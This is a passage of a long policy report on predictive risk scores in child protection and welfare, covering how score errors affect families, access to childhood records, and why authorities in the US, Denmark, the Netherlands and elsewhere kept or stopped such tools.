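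In Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues found that staff narrowed a racial gap in the scores. If the county had investigated every report that scored 15 or more and no others, it would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Staff actually investigated 62 and 53 percent. After the researchers redid the analysis with the county's help, GroupLens still credited staff with reducing the disparity. But the county never had this automatic rule, and most other cut-offs would have produced a smaller gap. The tool was also better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, although staff also weighed other factors, such as whether a child was in immediate danger.

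Scores can have more influence later in a case. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Investigation supervisors saw the score with the usual case records. They placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the others. There were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

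The average effect seems good, but supervisors who respond to accurate high scores may also respond to mistaken ones. If a Northampton family's file contains another person's history, the family could face a higher risk of losing a child, whereas a Douglas County team might have ignored the score. The trial does not show how supervisors treated wrong scores.

The Colorado tool did not use the current allegation, and Grimon and Mills think it helped that staff knew something the score did not include. Some newer tools do use the allegation. *Making sense of decision support systems in child protection* (Jørgensen and Nissen, 2022) examines one in Copenhagen, separate from Decision Support, that rates the urgency of a report from its text. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 past reports and social workers' assessments of them. If a caller's account is misleading, it can lead both a tool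 like this and the social worker to make the same mistake.

### What staff cannot find out for themselves

The Allegheny software fault was one of the easiest kinds of error for staff to work around, because the correct records were still in the database. Dana's wrong score of 18 is harder to catch, because a screener who doubts it and opens her history will find the removal of a baby, which looks like a good reason for the high score. The Douglas County teams did not question scores that fitted their view, and they expected families with long histories to have high scores.

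Much of what a screener knows about a family's current situation comes from the person who reported them. If that person is a former partner with a grudge, staff use his account to judge the score. Allegheny's screeners try to spot such reports, but without hearing from the parent, who may have messages or custody papers that would explain the call.

A caseworker meets the family only after the decision to investigate and does not see the score, so nobody compares the score with the family's account. If the caseworker asked about the earlier removal, Dana would say that she had never had another baby. The caseworker might then correct the file, but she would not know that the entry had helped start the investigation and could not report the score.

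A screener would not find the mistake by running the tool again either. If she left Dana out, the score would probably fall, because the stranger's history is in Dana's file. But that would only show her that Dana's records were behind the 18, which she would expect of a mother who had already lost a child to foster care.

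## Adults who were scored or recorded as children

Allegheny County began scoring children in August 2016, so anyone it scored that month at eight or older is now an adult. Callers reported about 34,000 children to the county between December 2016 and May 2018. If their ages were spread evenly, roughly half have since turned 18.

Some of these adults may want to know their score. Others have become parents, and a model may use their childhood records when someone reports a concern about their child. In Amsterdam, people who spent their teens on the Top400 list may want the city to admit it wronged them or delete its records on them.

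### Asking for a childhood score

In the invented case of the mistaken file, a caseworker questions 13-year-old Ruth Marlow at school. If she asks the county why when she is 25, it may well still have the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in 2019 that it keeps old scores for quality assurance and evaluation, and gave no date for deleting them.

Ruth would struggle to get the score. The county's public page offers no way for parents or adults who were scored as children to request one. Press coverage offers no example to follow either, because the Associated Press could not identify a flagged family first-hand, let alone a former child who had seen the score.

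The score might also outlast the records that explain it. Pennsylvania deletes its copy of an unfounded school report after about 16 months, although the county may keep its own. If the county did not keep a copy, Ruth could receive the score without any records to explain it.

Staff act on the highest score in the household, which could have been her brother Eli's, and a request for her own data might not cover his score. To check the calculation, she would need the weights of the version then in use and the values the software had looked up for everyone in the home, which the county's own staff struggled to trace in the early years.

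New York City's descriptions of its models mention no way for someone scored as a child to ask for their score. In Denmark, a 16-year-old scored in the 2018–2019 pilot is now in their twenties and would not find the score in their case file, because the pilot kept scores out of those files. The European right of access would help only if someone still held the score in a form that identified the child.

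### What British care leavers find in their files

The closest evidence on what adults gain from seeing their childhood records comes from the United Kingdom, where people who grew up in care can ask councils for their files. They do this through a subject access request, which anyone can use to obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, held workshops in 2023 with organisations that support care leavers. The ICO (2024) reported that people faced long delays, heavily redacted records and difficulty getting support. Staff struggled to work out what they could release from complicated files.

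The regulator then surveyed more than 200 people about their requests and wrote to the leaders of the organisations that hold the records. The letter, in the ICO's *Information Commissioner calls for organisations to create better records together* (2025), reports that 71 percent had struggled with poor communication and 69 percent had waited longer than expected. One person was still waiting after 16 years. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner writes to local authorities demanding change*, 59 percent did not receive enough information and 89 percent were left with questions or concerns.

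People with a bad experience had more reason to answer the survey, so these percentages may overstate how often requests go wrong. But the respondents had a legal right to make their requests and a regulator to enforce it, and Ruth would have neither in Allegheny.

Some files no longer exist. The ICO's *Looking after care records* tells organisations to admit as early as possible that they have lost or destroyed a record, and suggests giving whatever general information they can, such as details of the care provider. In 2025 the ICO fined the Scottish charity Birthlink £18,000 in a case about destroyed records, according to NEN's *Information Commissioner*. The record of a predictive score can also be incomplete, because an agency can keep the score and discard the version of the software that produced it.

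People value their files even when they cannot change anything. In the ICO's *People trying to access their own care records are being let down* (2025), Jim Goddard, chair of the Care Leavers Association, described reading his own file as "one of the most important experiences of my life". A file can hold letters and photographs as well as social workers' reports, and it may be the only account of a childhood that the person cannot remember. A score from 1 to 20 would give Ruth far less, though it might explain why a stranger came to her school.

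Care records can also support claims for compensation, such as applications to Scotland's redress scheme for people who were abused in care. The scheme has increased requests for records, and councils took years to answer some of them. After contacting all 32 Scottish councils, the regulator, the ICO, reprimanded Glasgow and Edinburgh for repeatedly missing the legal deadline, according to NEN's *ICO takes action to improve access to personal information*. The ICO says many councils have since improved but need to go further.

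Enforcement has become somewhat firmer. The regulator monitored 19 organisations across the UK in a 2025/26 pilot, and *Watchdog warns councils over care records delays* (Fox, 2025) reported that one council in the west of England was already under an enforcement notice. In June 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer, the regulator asked 55 senior social work professionals to commit to its standards on care records and warned that enforcement would follow where progress was too slow. The regulator has not published evidence that waiting times across the UK have fallen as a result.

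### When a parent's childhood counts

An adult's childhood records may affect her even if she never asks about them. If someone reports her child, software can look up records from her own childhood. New York City's severe-harm model, which helps choose investigations for extra review, takes into account whether a parent was abused as a child, according to Defector.

This variable records something that happened to the parent, not something she did. A girl who tells a teacher that her stepfather hits her may create a record that a model later counts when she has a baby. The published lists of variables do not include weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the record changes the score, or whether it always raises it. She also cannot get the record removed by showing that it is accurate and that she was the victim.

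The model predicts allegations that investigators substantiate, and investigators do not watch all parents equally. This weakens any defence of the variable on the grounds that it helps predict harm. Karlena Hamblin, the Brooklyn mother who grew up in foster care, told The Markup that the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) held a conference about her family's future when she was three months pregnant. After her daughter was born, a caseworker came every week. An agency will find more to record about a mother it visits weekly than about a neighbour it never visits, so part of the link between a childhood in care and later findings may reflect the extra attention.

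ACS says its audits check whether the model makes similar predictions for children with similar historical backgrounds. The audits can detect different predictions for two children whose mothers were both in foster care, but they cannot show whether a mother's time in foster care should count at all, because they use that history to decide which children to compare.

The city placed Hamblin's son in foster care in 2017, a year before the model came into use, so it cannot have influenced that decision. The boy was eight and still in care when The Markup published its account in May 2025, and Hamblin could see him for two supervised hours a month. "It's like I never had a chance to really feel freedom," she said of the years since she left care.

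Davene Roseborough entered foster care in New York at eight and left at 18. She told Defector that some of the homes had locks on the refrigerators, and that she suffered physical and sexual abuse. Authorities later took her son, who spent five years in care and was also abused there. Defector does not establish that a model scored her. But if an investigator had recorded the abuse in her foster homes, a model that uses records of a parent's childhood abuse could count it as a reason to scrutinize her more closely as a mother, even though the city had failed to protect her from it.

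Parents who were recorded as children may not know that their past is being used to score them. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* found that families did not know their most intimate circumstances were being turned into scores. The essay draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York and more than 1,300 pages of public records. The sample of parents is too small to show how common this is, but the finding is consistent with the city's practice of not telling families about their scores.

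Jasmine Mitchell, whom ACS investigated twice without supporting either allegation, told The Markup that she was "still in the database". Her daughter, whom investigators also interviewed, may be there too. If the daughter has children, a future model could treat those unsupported investigations as part of a parent's childhood history. An adult in that position would have more reason to ask for the records to be deleted than to ask for the score.

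### Why people on Amsterdam's list did not sue

In July 2016, Amsterdam used ProKid Plus to help choose 125 children and young adults aged 12 to 23, who are now between 22 and 33. The people best placed to challenge the Top400 in court were by then adults who could have sued without their parents.

The Dutch group PILP talked to several people who had been on the list. EDRi reports that many agreed something should be done but did not want to be visibly connected with it. They had grown up and wanted to leave the programme behind. Many were still living with trauma and fear, and worried that publicity would harm them again. Some joined an advisory group, which met before each step the campaigners took. After the mayor dismissed the criticism, there was support for strong legal action, as long as the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case.

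That plan protected people's privacy, but an organisation, though it can argue that a policy was unlawful, can't give a first-hand account of having its schooling disrupted by a director's calls or being watched by street coaches.

Wanting a record erased can also conflict with wanting it acknowledged. Someone who persuades the city to delete his file loses proof that he was on the list, which he might need if the city ever offered compensation. Scottish applicants for redress rely on this kind of record. A city could avoid the conflict by giving people a copy before deleting its own, or by moving the file to an archive that directors and police cannot search.

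### Payments to the children of the Dutch benefits affair

In another Dutch case, the state has paid more than 100,000 children and young adults for harm that first affected their parents. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. The model scored parents, not children, and had no connection with child protection.

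Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials investigated the parents it selected and stopped their benefits. The officials could not see which information had produced a score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. A missing signature could lead to a demand to repay large sums at once. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and families lost homes and broke up. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty does not blame the model alone, because strict rules and harsh debt collection caused much of the harm.

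That mixture of causes could have made compensation very hard to claim, but under the children's scheme nobody has to prove that the model selected the parent or that the debts harmed the child. The Dutch government told parliament that a child qualifies automatically once the state recognises a parent as a victim.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report, gives the position at the end of 2025:

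| Children's scheme | Number or amount |
|---|---|
| Children known to the recovery office | 122,715 |
| Children who had received a decision | 121,311 |
| Children who had received a payment | 115,368 |
| Maximum payment | €10,000 |
| Objections since the scheme began | 588 |

The amount of each payment depends on the child's age on 1 July 2023. The Dutch government's answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), give an average payment of about €7,000, which implies a total of about €800 million. Recipients can object because each payment follows a formal decision, whereas young people in Amsterdam could not object to their place on the Top400.

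Recipients also get help from their municipality with housing, work, health and other matters. Young people with serious debts can have them settled, at an average of €18,000, but the Dutch government has refused a general scheme for student loans. *Invoeringstoets kindregeling*, a review of the children's scheme by the benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen, found signs that the payments were too small.

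That review also describes how officials wanted to inform parents first, because a child might otherwise learn from a state letter what had happened to the family. Any agency that wrote to people about their childhood scores would face the same problem. A letter telling Ruth about an old score would reveal that somebody had reported her mother. Allegheny could wait for adults to ask, as UK councils mostly do, but then people who do not know that the tool exists will never find out that they were scored.

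Parents in the affair can also see their files. According to the government's answers, the average wait for a redacted file fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 days in early 2026, so an agency with enough staff can shorten delays. Of 2,376 parents approached about their requests for a fuller personal file, 1,207 no longer wanted one, often because the standard file was enough. Many scored families may likewise find a short file that explains one decision more useful than everything an agency holds.

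### Children placed in care

The Dutch government reported that authorities placed 2,090 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and June 2022, and that 645 were still in care at the end of June. The count is incomplete, partly because more parents were still coming forward.

Researchers disagree about how far the affair caused those removals. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) found that affected families were often under child-protection measures, but saw no evidence that being wronged had led to extra ones. Its study could include only parents whose cases the recovery office had fully assessed. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, an official commission chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, concluded in March 2025 that wrongful demands for repayment had played a large part in the removals and that many need not have happened.

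The statisticians looked for a higher rate across a large group, and they could have missed a modest rise because their data were incomplete. The commission talked to parents and children and read case files, which could show how debt had pushed a particular family towards crisis. But it studied families that had already had a child removed, so its evidence cannot establish how many of them would have lost the child without the affair. A former foster child who wants to know why a court removed her needs evidence like the commission's, from her own file.

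The standard payment is set by age, regardless of whether a child went into care. Young people whom authorities removed from home can get extra help, including from a team that works to restore contact between parents and children. Herstel Toeslagen's *Geraakt door de toeslagenaffaire en uithuisgeplaatst* (2025), a factsheet for these young people, lists mental health problems, missed schooling and little or no contact with parents among the lasting effects. It also promises that the state will honestly acknowledge that the affair caused serious problems, the kind of acknowledgement that people on Amsterdam's list did not get.

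## Why some tools were stopped and others kept

Ministers, agency heads and members of parliament have stopped child-protection models, and in one Danish case the researchers who had built the model stopped it. No family is known to have stopped one by challenging its own score.

### Gladsaxe's points system

Gladsaxe, a suburb of Copenhagen, began the first Danish project in 2017 because its officials thought they learned about struggling children too late. For example, the employment office might be the first to hear that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant, but it had no simple way to tell child-protection staff. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder used 39 interviews and 63 documents to study this project and the three other Danish attempts between 2017 and 2022. None of the four models went into full use.

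The Gladsaxe model would have combined records from several departments and given each family points. Alfter (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, lists 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. Divorce also added points. An unemployed mother who had missed one appointment of each kind would have had 1,800 points, fewer than a mother whose only risk factor was mental illness. A caseworker would have contacted the highest-scoring families to offer voluntary help.

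Officials thought the design protected privacy because the software would go through everyone's records and staff would see only the families it picked out. This "statistical black hole", as they called it, would have kept staff from browsing strangers' files but also made a total hard to dispute. The head of child protection said that she and her colleagues could not access the combined data, so if asked about a missed appointment, a caseworker could not have checked it there.

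Danish privacy rules required a municipality to get people's consent before merging their records in this way. Gladsaxe and two other municipalities, Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande, asked for an exemption. The Ministry of the Interior liked the idea but turned Gladsaxe down because it wanted to change the law for the whole country.

In March 2018 the government included the model in its "ghetto plan", a package of measures for poor neighbourhoods that it described as parallel societies. It presented the model as a way to find children whose parents came from countries where the law allowed violence in the home. The newspaper *Politiken* reported that the government wanted to monitor every family with children and award them points. Danes joked that single parents had better not forget the dentist, and several parties withdrew their support. In September a minister still spoke of a planned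 law, but by December the legal affairs spokesperson of Liberal Alliance, a coalition party, said the government had shelved it. Without an exemption or a new law, Gladsaxe put the project on hold indefinitely.

Alfter describes the system as already extended to all families with children. But the officials Ratner and Schrøder interviewed stopped before finishing the model, so probably no family ever had a total score to contest.

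The points system was easy to criticise because any reader could add up their own score. Most of the anger was about which facts counted, and correcting a family's file would not change that. Parliament could act on the objection because the project needed a new law. Allegheny County already held linked records and let call screeners read them before it had a model, so its critics had no similar vote in which to defeat it.

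### The project whose own lawyers approved it

The researchers behind Decision Support, the Danish tool that gives a score from 1 to 10, tried to distance their tool from Gladsaxe's. Theirs ran only after someone had reported a child, and it used only records that social workers could already open. In October 2018 they wrote that testing it in practice was ethically sound.

In January 2020 a technology magazine called the tool a shadow version of the Gladsaxe model. In 2021, three years before Hansen and colleagues published their audit, another magazine worked with a science student and found that the score rose with a child's age. One professor called the project irresponsible. The researchers answered in the press and replaced their earlier reports with new ones. Their later model ranks children against others of the same age, so the criticism probably helped change the formula, though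 too late for the children in the pilot.

A specialist in social and administrative law raised a different objection in the summer of 2021. Danish authorities must gather enough information to decide a case properly, but no more than the case needs. The lawyers called gathering too much "over-illuminating" a case. A social worker judges how much each case needs, whereas the tool looked up the same variables for every child. If a school reports that a girl has come without a winter coat for a week, a social worker might settle the matter by phoning her parents, but the tool would already have checked whether she had been in foster care in the past year.

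The project went back to the law firm Poul Schmith, which had approved the tool in 2021. Poul Schmith's *Notat om mulig ”overbelysning” af sager som følge af anvendelse af Beslutningsstøtten* (2022) reached the same conclusion as before, on several grounds:

- The law has no separate rules for a first look at a report. The municipality must find out whether the child needs special support, and must decide within 24 hours whether the child is in danger.
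- The tool used only information that the municipality already held. The firm contrasted it with a 2005 case in which an authority asked a taxpayer for three months of income records before refusing him legal aid, although the 3,000 kroner in dispute was plainly too little to justify a lawsuit.
- Whoever sent the report had thought that the child might need help.
- Staff could hardly tell that a report was groundless without checking for earlier reports and placements.

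The firm's last argument strongly supports looking up earlier reports, but it does not show that every child's case needs every variable. Its point about information already held has limited force, because the GDPR restricts how authorities use data as well as how they collect it. The firm acknowledged that nobody had yet put the criticism in writing, and that it might change its view if someone named a common type of report that staff could dismiss at a glance. It also advised that a separate statute would give the tool a safer legal basis.

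The researchers decided against testing the tool on real cases. VIA University College's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), the project's own announcement, gives two reasons. The team wanted to be cautious while lawyers disagreed, and it had to finish any test before a new Children's Act, expected in April 2023, took effect. The project manager gave Ratner and Schrøder a third reason, that the team would have faced even more criticism if it had gone ahead on its lawyers' word alone. The critics' doubts were enough to stop the test, without an order or a lawsuit, because the researchers needed municipalities and social workers to trust them.

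The decision did not help the families in the 208 cases from the first pilot. Nobody had told them about their scores at the time, and the announcement mentions no plan to tell them. The decision also ended the researchers' chance to learn how families experienced the tool in real cases, which had been one of their original aims. The researchers continued until the end of 2023 by giving test cases to social workers.

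### Two Danish tools that nobody outside attacked

Two other municipalities, which Ratner and Schrøder do not name, started projects in 2019 and tried to avoid the earlier mistakes. One received about 7,000 reports a year and wanted software to pick out the urgent ones. After the press criticised Decision Support, the municipality worried that staff would follow the software without thinking, so it showed them the ratings only at weekly meetings, after they had decided which reports to prioritise. An evaluation found that accuracy was rather low and that staff did not trust the tool. In 2022 the municipality was still running it in the background, mostly to keep its technical staff in practice.

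The other municipality used software to find reports in a crowded inbox. Managers named it Naomi Notifications and introduced it as a new colleague who would improve with training. Staff treated it as a search function and gave it little feedback, and it began to mark emails wrongly. A European court ruling had also cast doubt on the American cloud service it ran on. A new manager asked about its yearly cost of 40,000 kroner, and the municipality shut it down.

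Neither tool had much effect on families, so there was little to appeal. Both municipalities had narrowed their plans because of what happened to Gladsaxe, so the 2018 press coverage also protected families in places journalists did not write about.

### The Danish bill of November 2026

In 2026, Denmark still had no general law allowing authorities to use AI on personal data, according to Küçüksu and Olsen's *AI i den offentlige sektor*. But the Danish data protection authority expects a clear legal basis for such use, even where caseworkers may lawfully read the same records, because it regards AI as an especially intrusive way of handling personal data.

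The authority applied this view in 2022 to Asta, a tool that predicted how long newly unemployed people would need the job centre. It found that municipalities had no legal basis for using Asta, and its maker, Schultz, withdrew it. In 2023 the authority reached a similar view of a Copenhagen project to identify residents who might benefit from rehabilitation. The Social Services Act required municipalities to provide that help but did not mention processing data in this way. The authority also gave weight to the residents' vulnerability and the possibility that they would not expect an algorithm to assess them.

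Küçüksu and Olsen criticise these opinions for treating AI as a single thing instead of examining what each system did. They describe a "digital graveyard" of publicly funded projects that nobody used. One national programme completed 22 trial projects, and authorities put six of them into operation. Legal uncertainty was the second most common obstacle, after problems with data.

Decision Support would probably have met the same objection, because it handled sensitive information about children and the duty to assess reports, like the duty to provide rehabilitation, did not mention algorithms. The researchers' caution therefore looks reasonable in hindsight, even if their law firm had described the general rules of administrative law correctly.

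The government is now trying to fill the gap with an AI law. A first draft lapsed in February 2026, when the prime minister called an election. The government published a new draft in September, according to the digital agency's consultation page, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026). It presented the bill, L 99, on 11 November, and Computerworld's *Lovforslag klar* (2026) gave 3 December as the date of the first reading.

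The law is meant to give public bodies a general basis for developing and using AI on personal data. If the final version covers reports about children, it could remove the legal obstacle that stopped Decision Support. Poul Schmith had recommended a statute for that tool alone, which could have specified which records it was allowed to use. A general law leaves more of that choice to each authority.

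The bill's critics have focused on human control. David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of Mimer Cybersecurity, told Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) that the September draft did not set clear enough requirements for human control. Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reports that social workers might receive AI recommendations about the next step in a case. In that article, Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy chair of the social workers' union, saw advantages in this but also gave a warning.

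In its comments on the February draft, Dansk Selskab for Almen Medicin (2026), the Danish society of general practitioners, asked that authorities record which data a model had used, what it had produced and which version was running. Of the proposals made, this one would help a scored person most, because someone scored at 13 could use the record at 25 to find out how the score was produced.

The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach, but Denmark had not appointed one by August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

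### Agencies that judged their tools unfair or unreliable

California explored a statewide model for years before dropping it in 2019. A spokesman, Scott Murray, told Ho and Burke that the state ended the project because of what it found when it studied how the tool might affect racial equity. California never used the model on live reports, so there were no scores to correct.

Oregon began using its tool in 2018. In April 2022 the Associated Press published Ho and Burke's article on the risks of such models, and Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, asked the state's human services department about racial bias. Within weeks the department told hotline staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. It said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated, and it replaced the model with the Structured Decision Making checklist. The department made the decision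 itself and announced no review of the investigations that had followed from the scores.

Similar evidence led to a different result in Los Angeles County, which was piloting a model that picked out the riskiest open investigations. In the first few months in Lancaster, Black children accounted for nearly half of the investigations the model flagged but made up 22 percent of the city's children. The county did not immediately explain the gap, and said it would decide later in 2022 whether to expand the tool. It was still using the model in April 2024. The comparison is flawed because the model chose from children already under investigation, and Black children may have been over-represented among them. Only the county could check this, and it also decided whether to keep the tool.

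Illinois stopped using its risk model because of errors. Its child-welfare agency had bought the model, which estimated a child's chance of death or serious injury, from a non-profit and a software company. The model rated thousands of children at 90 percent or more, and caseworkers could not deal with all the alerts. Some children it had not flagged died. In December 2017 the agency's director, Beverly Walker, said the agency was ending the programme because the model did not predict the worst cases. The extreme ratings probably led to closer scrutiny of some children, but Illinois did not offer their families anything.

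Two other governments dropped models that did not work well enough:

- The London borough of Hackney concluded by 2019 that its early-help model had not produced the benefits it expected, partly because of poor data.
- Japan's Children and Families Agency tested a model that advised officials whether to take a child into temporary custody. Reviewers judged about 60 of its 100 scores on past cases to be wrong, and in 2025 the agency put off introducing it.

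Japan's test is the better example for other agencies because it took place before the tool could affect a family. Specialists reviewed each score alongside the case and could identify the ones that made no sense, whereas an AUC doesn't show which children a model misjudged.

New Zealand's social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the country's study on ethical grounds, objecting that children were not lab rats. Researchers would have scored newborns and then waited to see which of them came to harm, to check the model's accuracy. Rhema Vaithianathan, who had worked on the New Zealand model, then led the team that won the contract in Allegheny County, where officials had begun looking for a developer in 2014.

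### How Allegheny kept its model

Allegheny County had prepared for criticism before anyone received a score. It describes a process of several years that included an open competition for the contract, talks with the community, tests of the model and an ethics review. The local Richard King Mellon Foundation supported the competition. Besides the Stanford evaluation, the county commissioned the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates to study how the tool changed the work of call screeners.

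Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social work scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the ethics review. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. They reasoned that screeners have to make a prediction about every report anyway, and more accurate predictions mean fewer needless investigations and fewer children left in danger. If that is right, refusing to use the more accurate method also needs a justification.

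The argument holds even with the county's corrected, lower AUC if screeners without the tool did worse. Evidence from before 2016 suggests that they did, but it relies on the model's own risk levels, which somewhat favours the model. Accuracy also does not settle whether a mother may see her own score. A model can make fewer mistakes than a screener, but its mistakes can be harder to find because a screener can at least say which fact caused concern.

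The two reviewers made recommendations, and the county published a formal response. The county did not later give families a right to see or appeal a score.

The county changed the model several times without having to stop using it, mostly to fix problems that screeners, analysts and outside statisticians had found. It made no comparable change to address objections to the whole idea of scoring families.

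A county that commissions its own evaluations chooses the questions. The Stanford team measured screening accuracy, racial gaps and workload. It did not ask a sample of families to read their records and mark the errors, which would have shown how often a case like Dana Marlow's occurs. The county has since helped other places assess and design models like its own, so its choice of questions may have spread.

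New York City likewise kept and retrained its severe-harm model, although the city's own audit had found that most of the model's flags were probably wrong. An agency will usually repair a model rather than drop it if it believes its earlier method was worse. Neither Allegheny nor New York needed anyone's permission to keep using its model.

### Disability law and federal policy

Andrew and Lauren Hackney (no connection with the London borough), the Pittsburgh-area couple whose daughter went into foster care, took their suspicions to federal civil rights officials. The US Justice Department enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids state and local governments to discriminate against disabled people. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the department's civil rights lawyers were examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

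The inquiry had power that the ACLU's audit lacked, because the department can demand records, negotiate changes and sue. By the end of 2024 the department had announced no finding or settlement, so the Hackneys could not learn from the inquiry whether the model had flagged them.

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that seemed to strengthen cases like theirs. The rule is based on section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as child-welfare agencies do. It bars those agencies from deciding, on the basis of speculation, stereotypes or generalisations, that a parent with a disability cannot safely care for a child.

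A parent could argue that a risk score relies on speculation or stereotype when it rises because she once used a public mental health clinic. The model treats her as it treats others with the same record, whatever she is like as a mother. The county could reply that the model's weights come from data about past cases, not speculation or stereotype, and that a score leads at most to an investigation, in which a caseworker looks at the parent herself. The ACLU's finding that the model was almost as accurate without the disability records would help the parent, because it suggests that the county could do without them.

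The rule took effect in July 2024, and Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn it that September. If a court struck down only the rule, the 1973 statute would still bind agencies, but a parent would have to argue from its general wording, without a provision written for child welfare.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on foster care that told the health department to help states use predictive analytics and AI. The order mentions recruiting foster carers, matching them with children and spending federal money more effectively. These uses differ from screening, though a model that matches children with carers could affect a child's life just as much. The order gives families and former foster children no right to learn of a score.

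The table compares the results of each form of oversight. No form is known to have led an agency to reopen a scored family's case, apologise or pay compensation.

| Form of oversight | Where something changed | Where the tool stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Press exposure | Gladsaxe's plan lost its political support in 2018, and Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 | New York City kept its model after journalists listed its variables in 2025 |
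| Outside audit | Journalists' test for age bias probably influenced the later Danish model | Allegheny kept its tool after the ACLU's analysis in 2023 |
| Legal review | Outside lawyers' doubts ended the plan for live tests in Denmark in 2022 | Allegheny has faced no known court ruling on a family's score |
| Regulator | The Danish data protection authority's opinion led to the withdrawal of the job-centre tool Asta in 2022 | The Justice Department had announced no outcome on Allegheny by the end of 2024 |
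| Legislature | Danish parties withdrew their support for the Gladsaxe plan in 2018 | New York State's bill on automated tools had not passed by May 2025 |
| Agency's own test or commissioned evaluation | California, Illinois, Hackney and Japan gave up or postponed their models | Allegheny revised its model and kept it |
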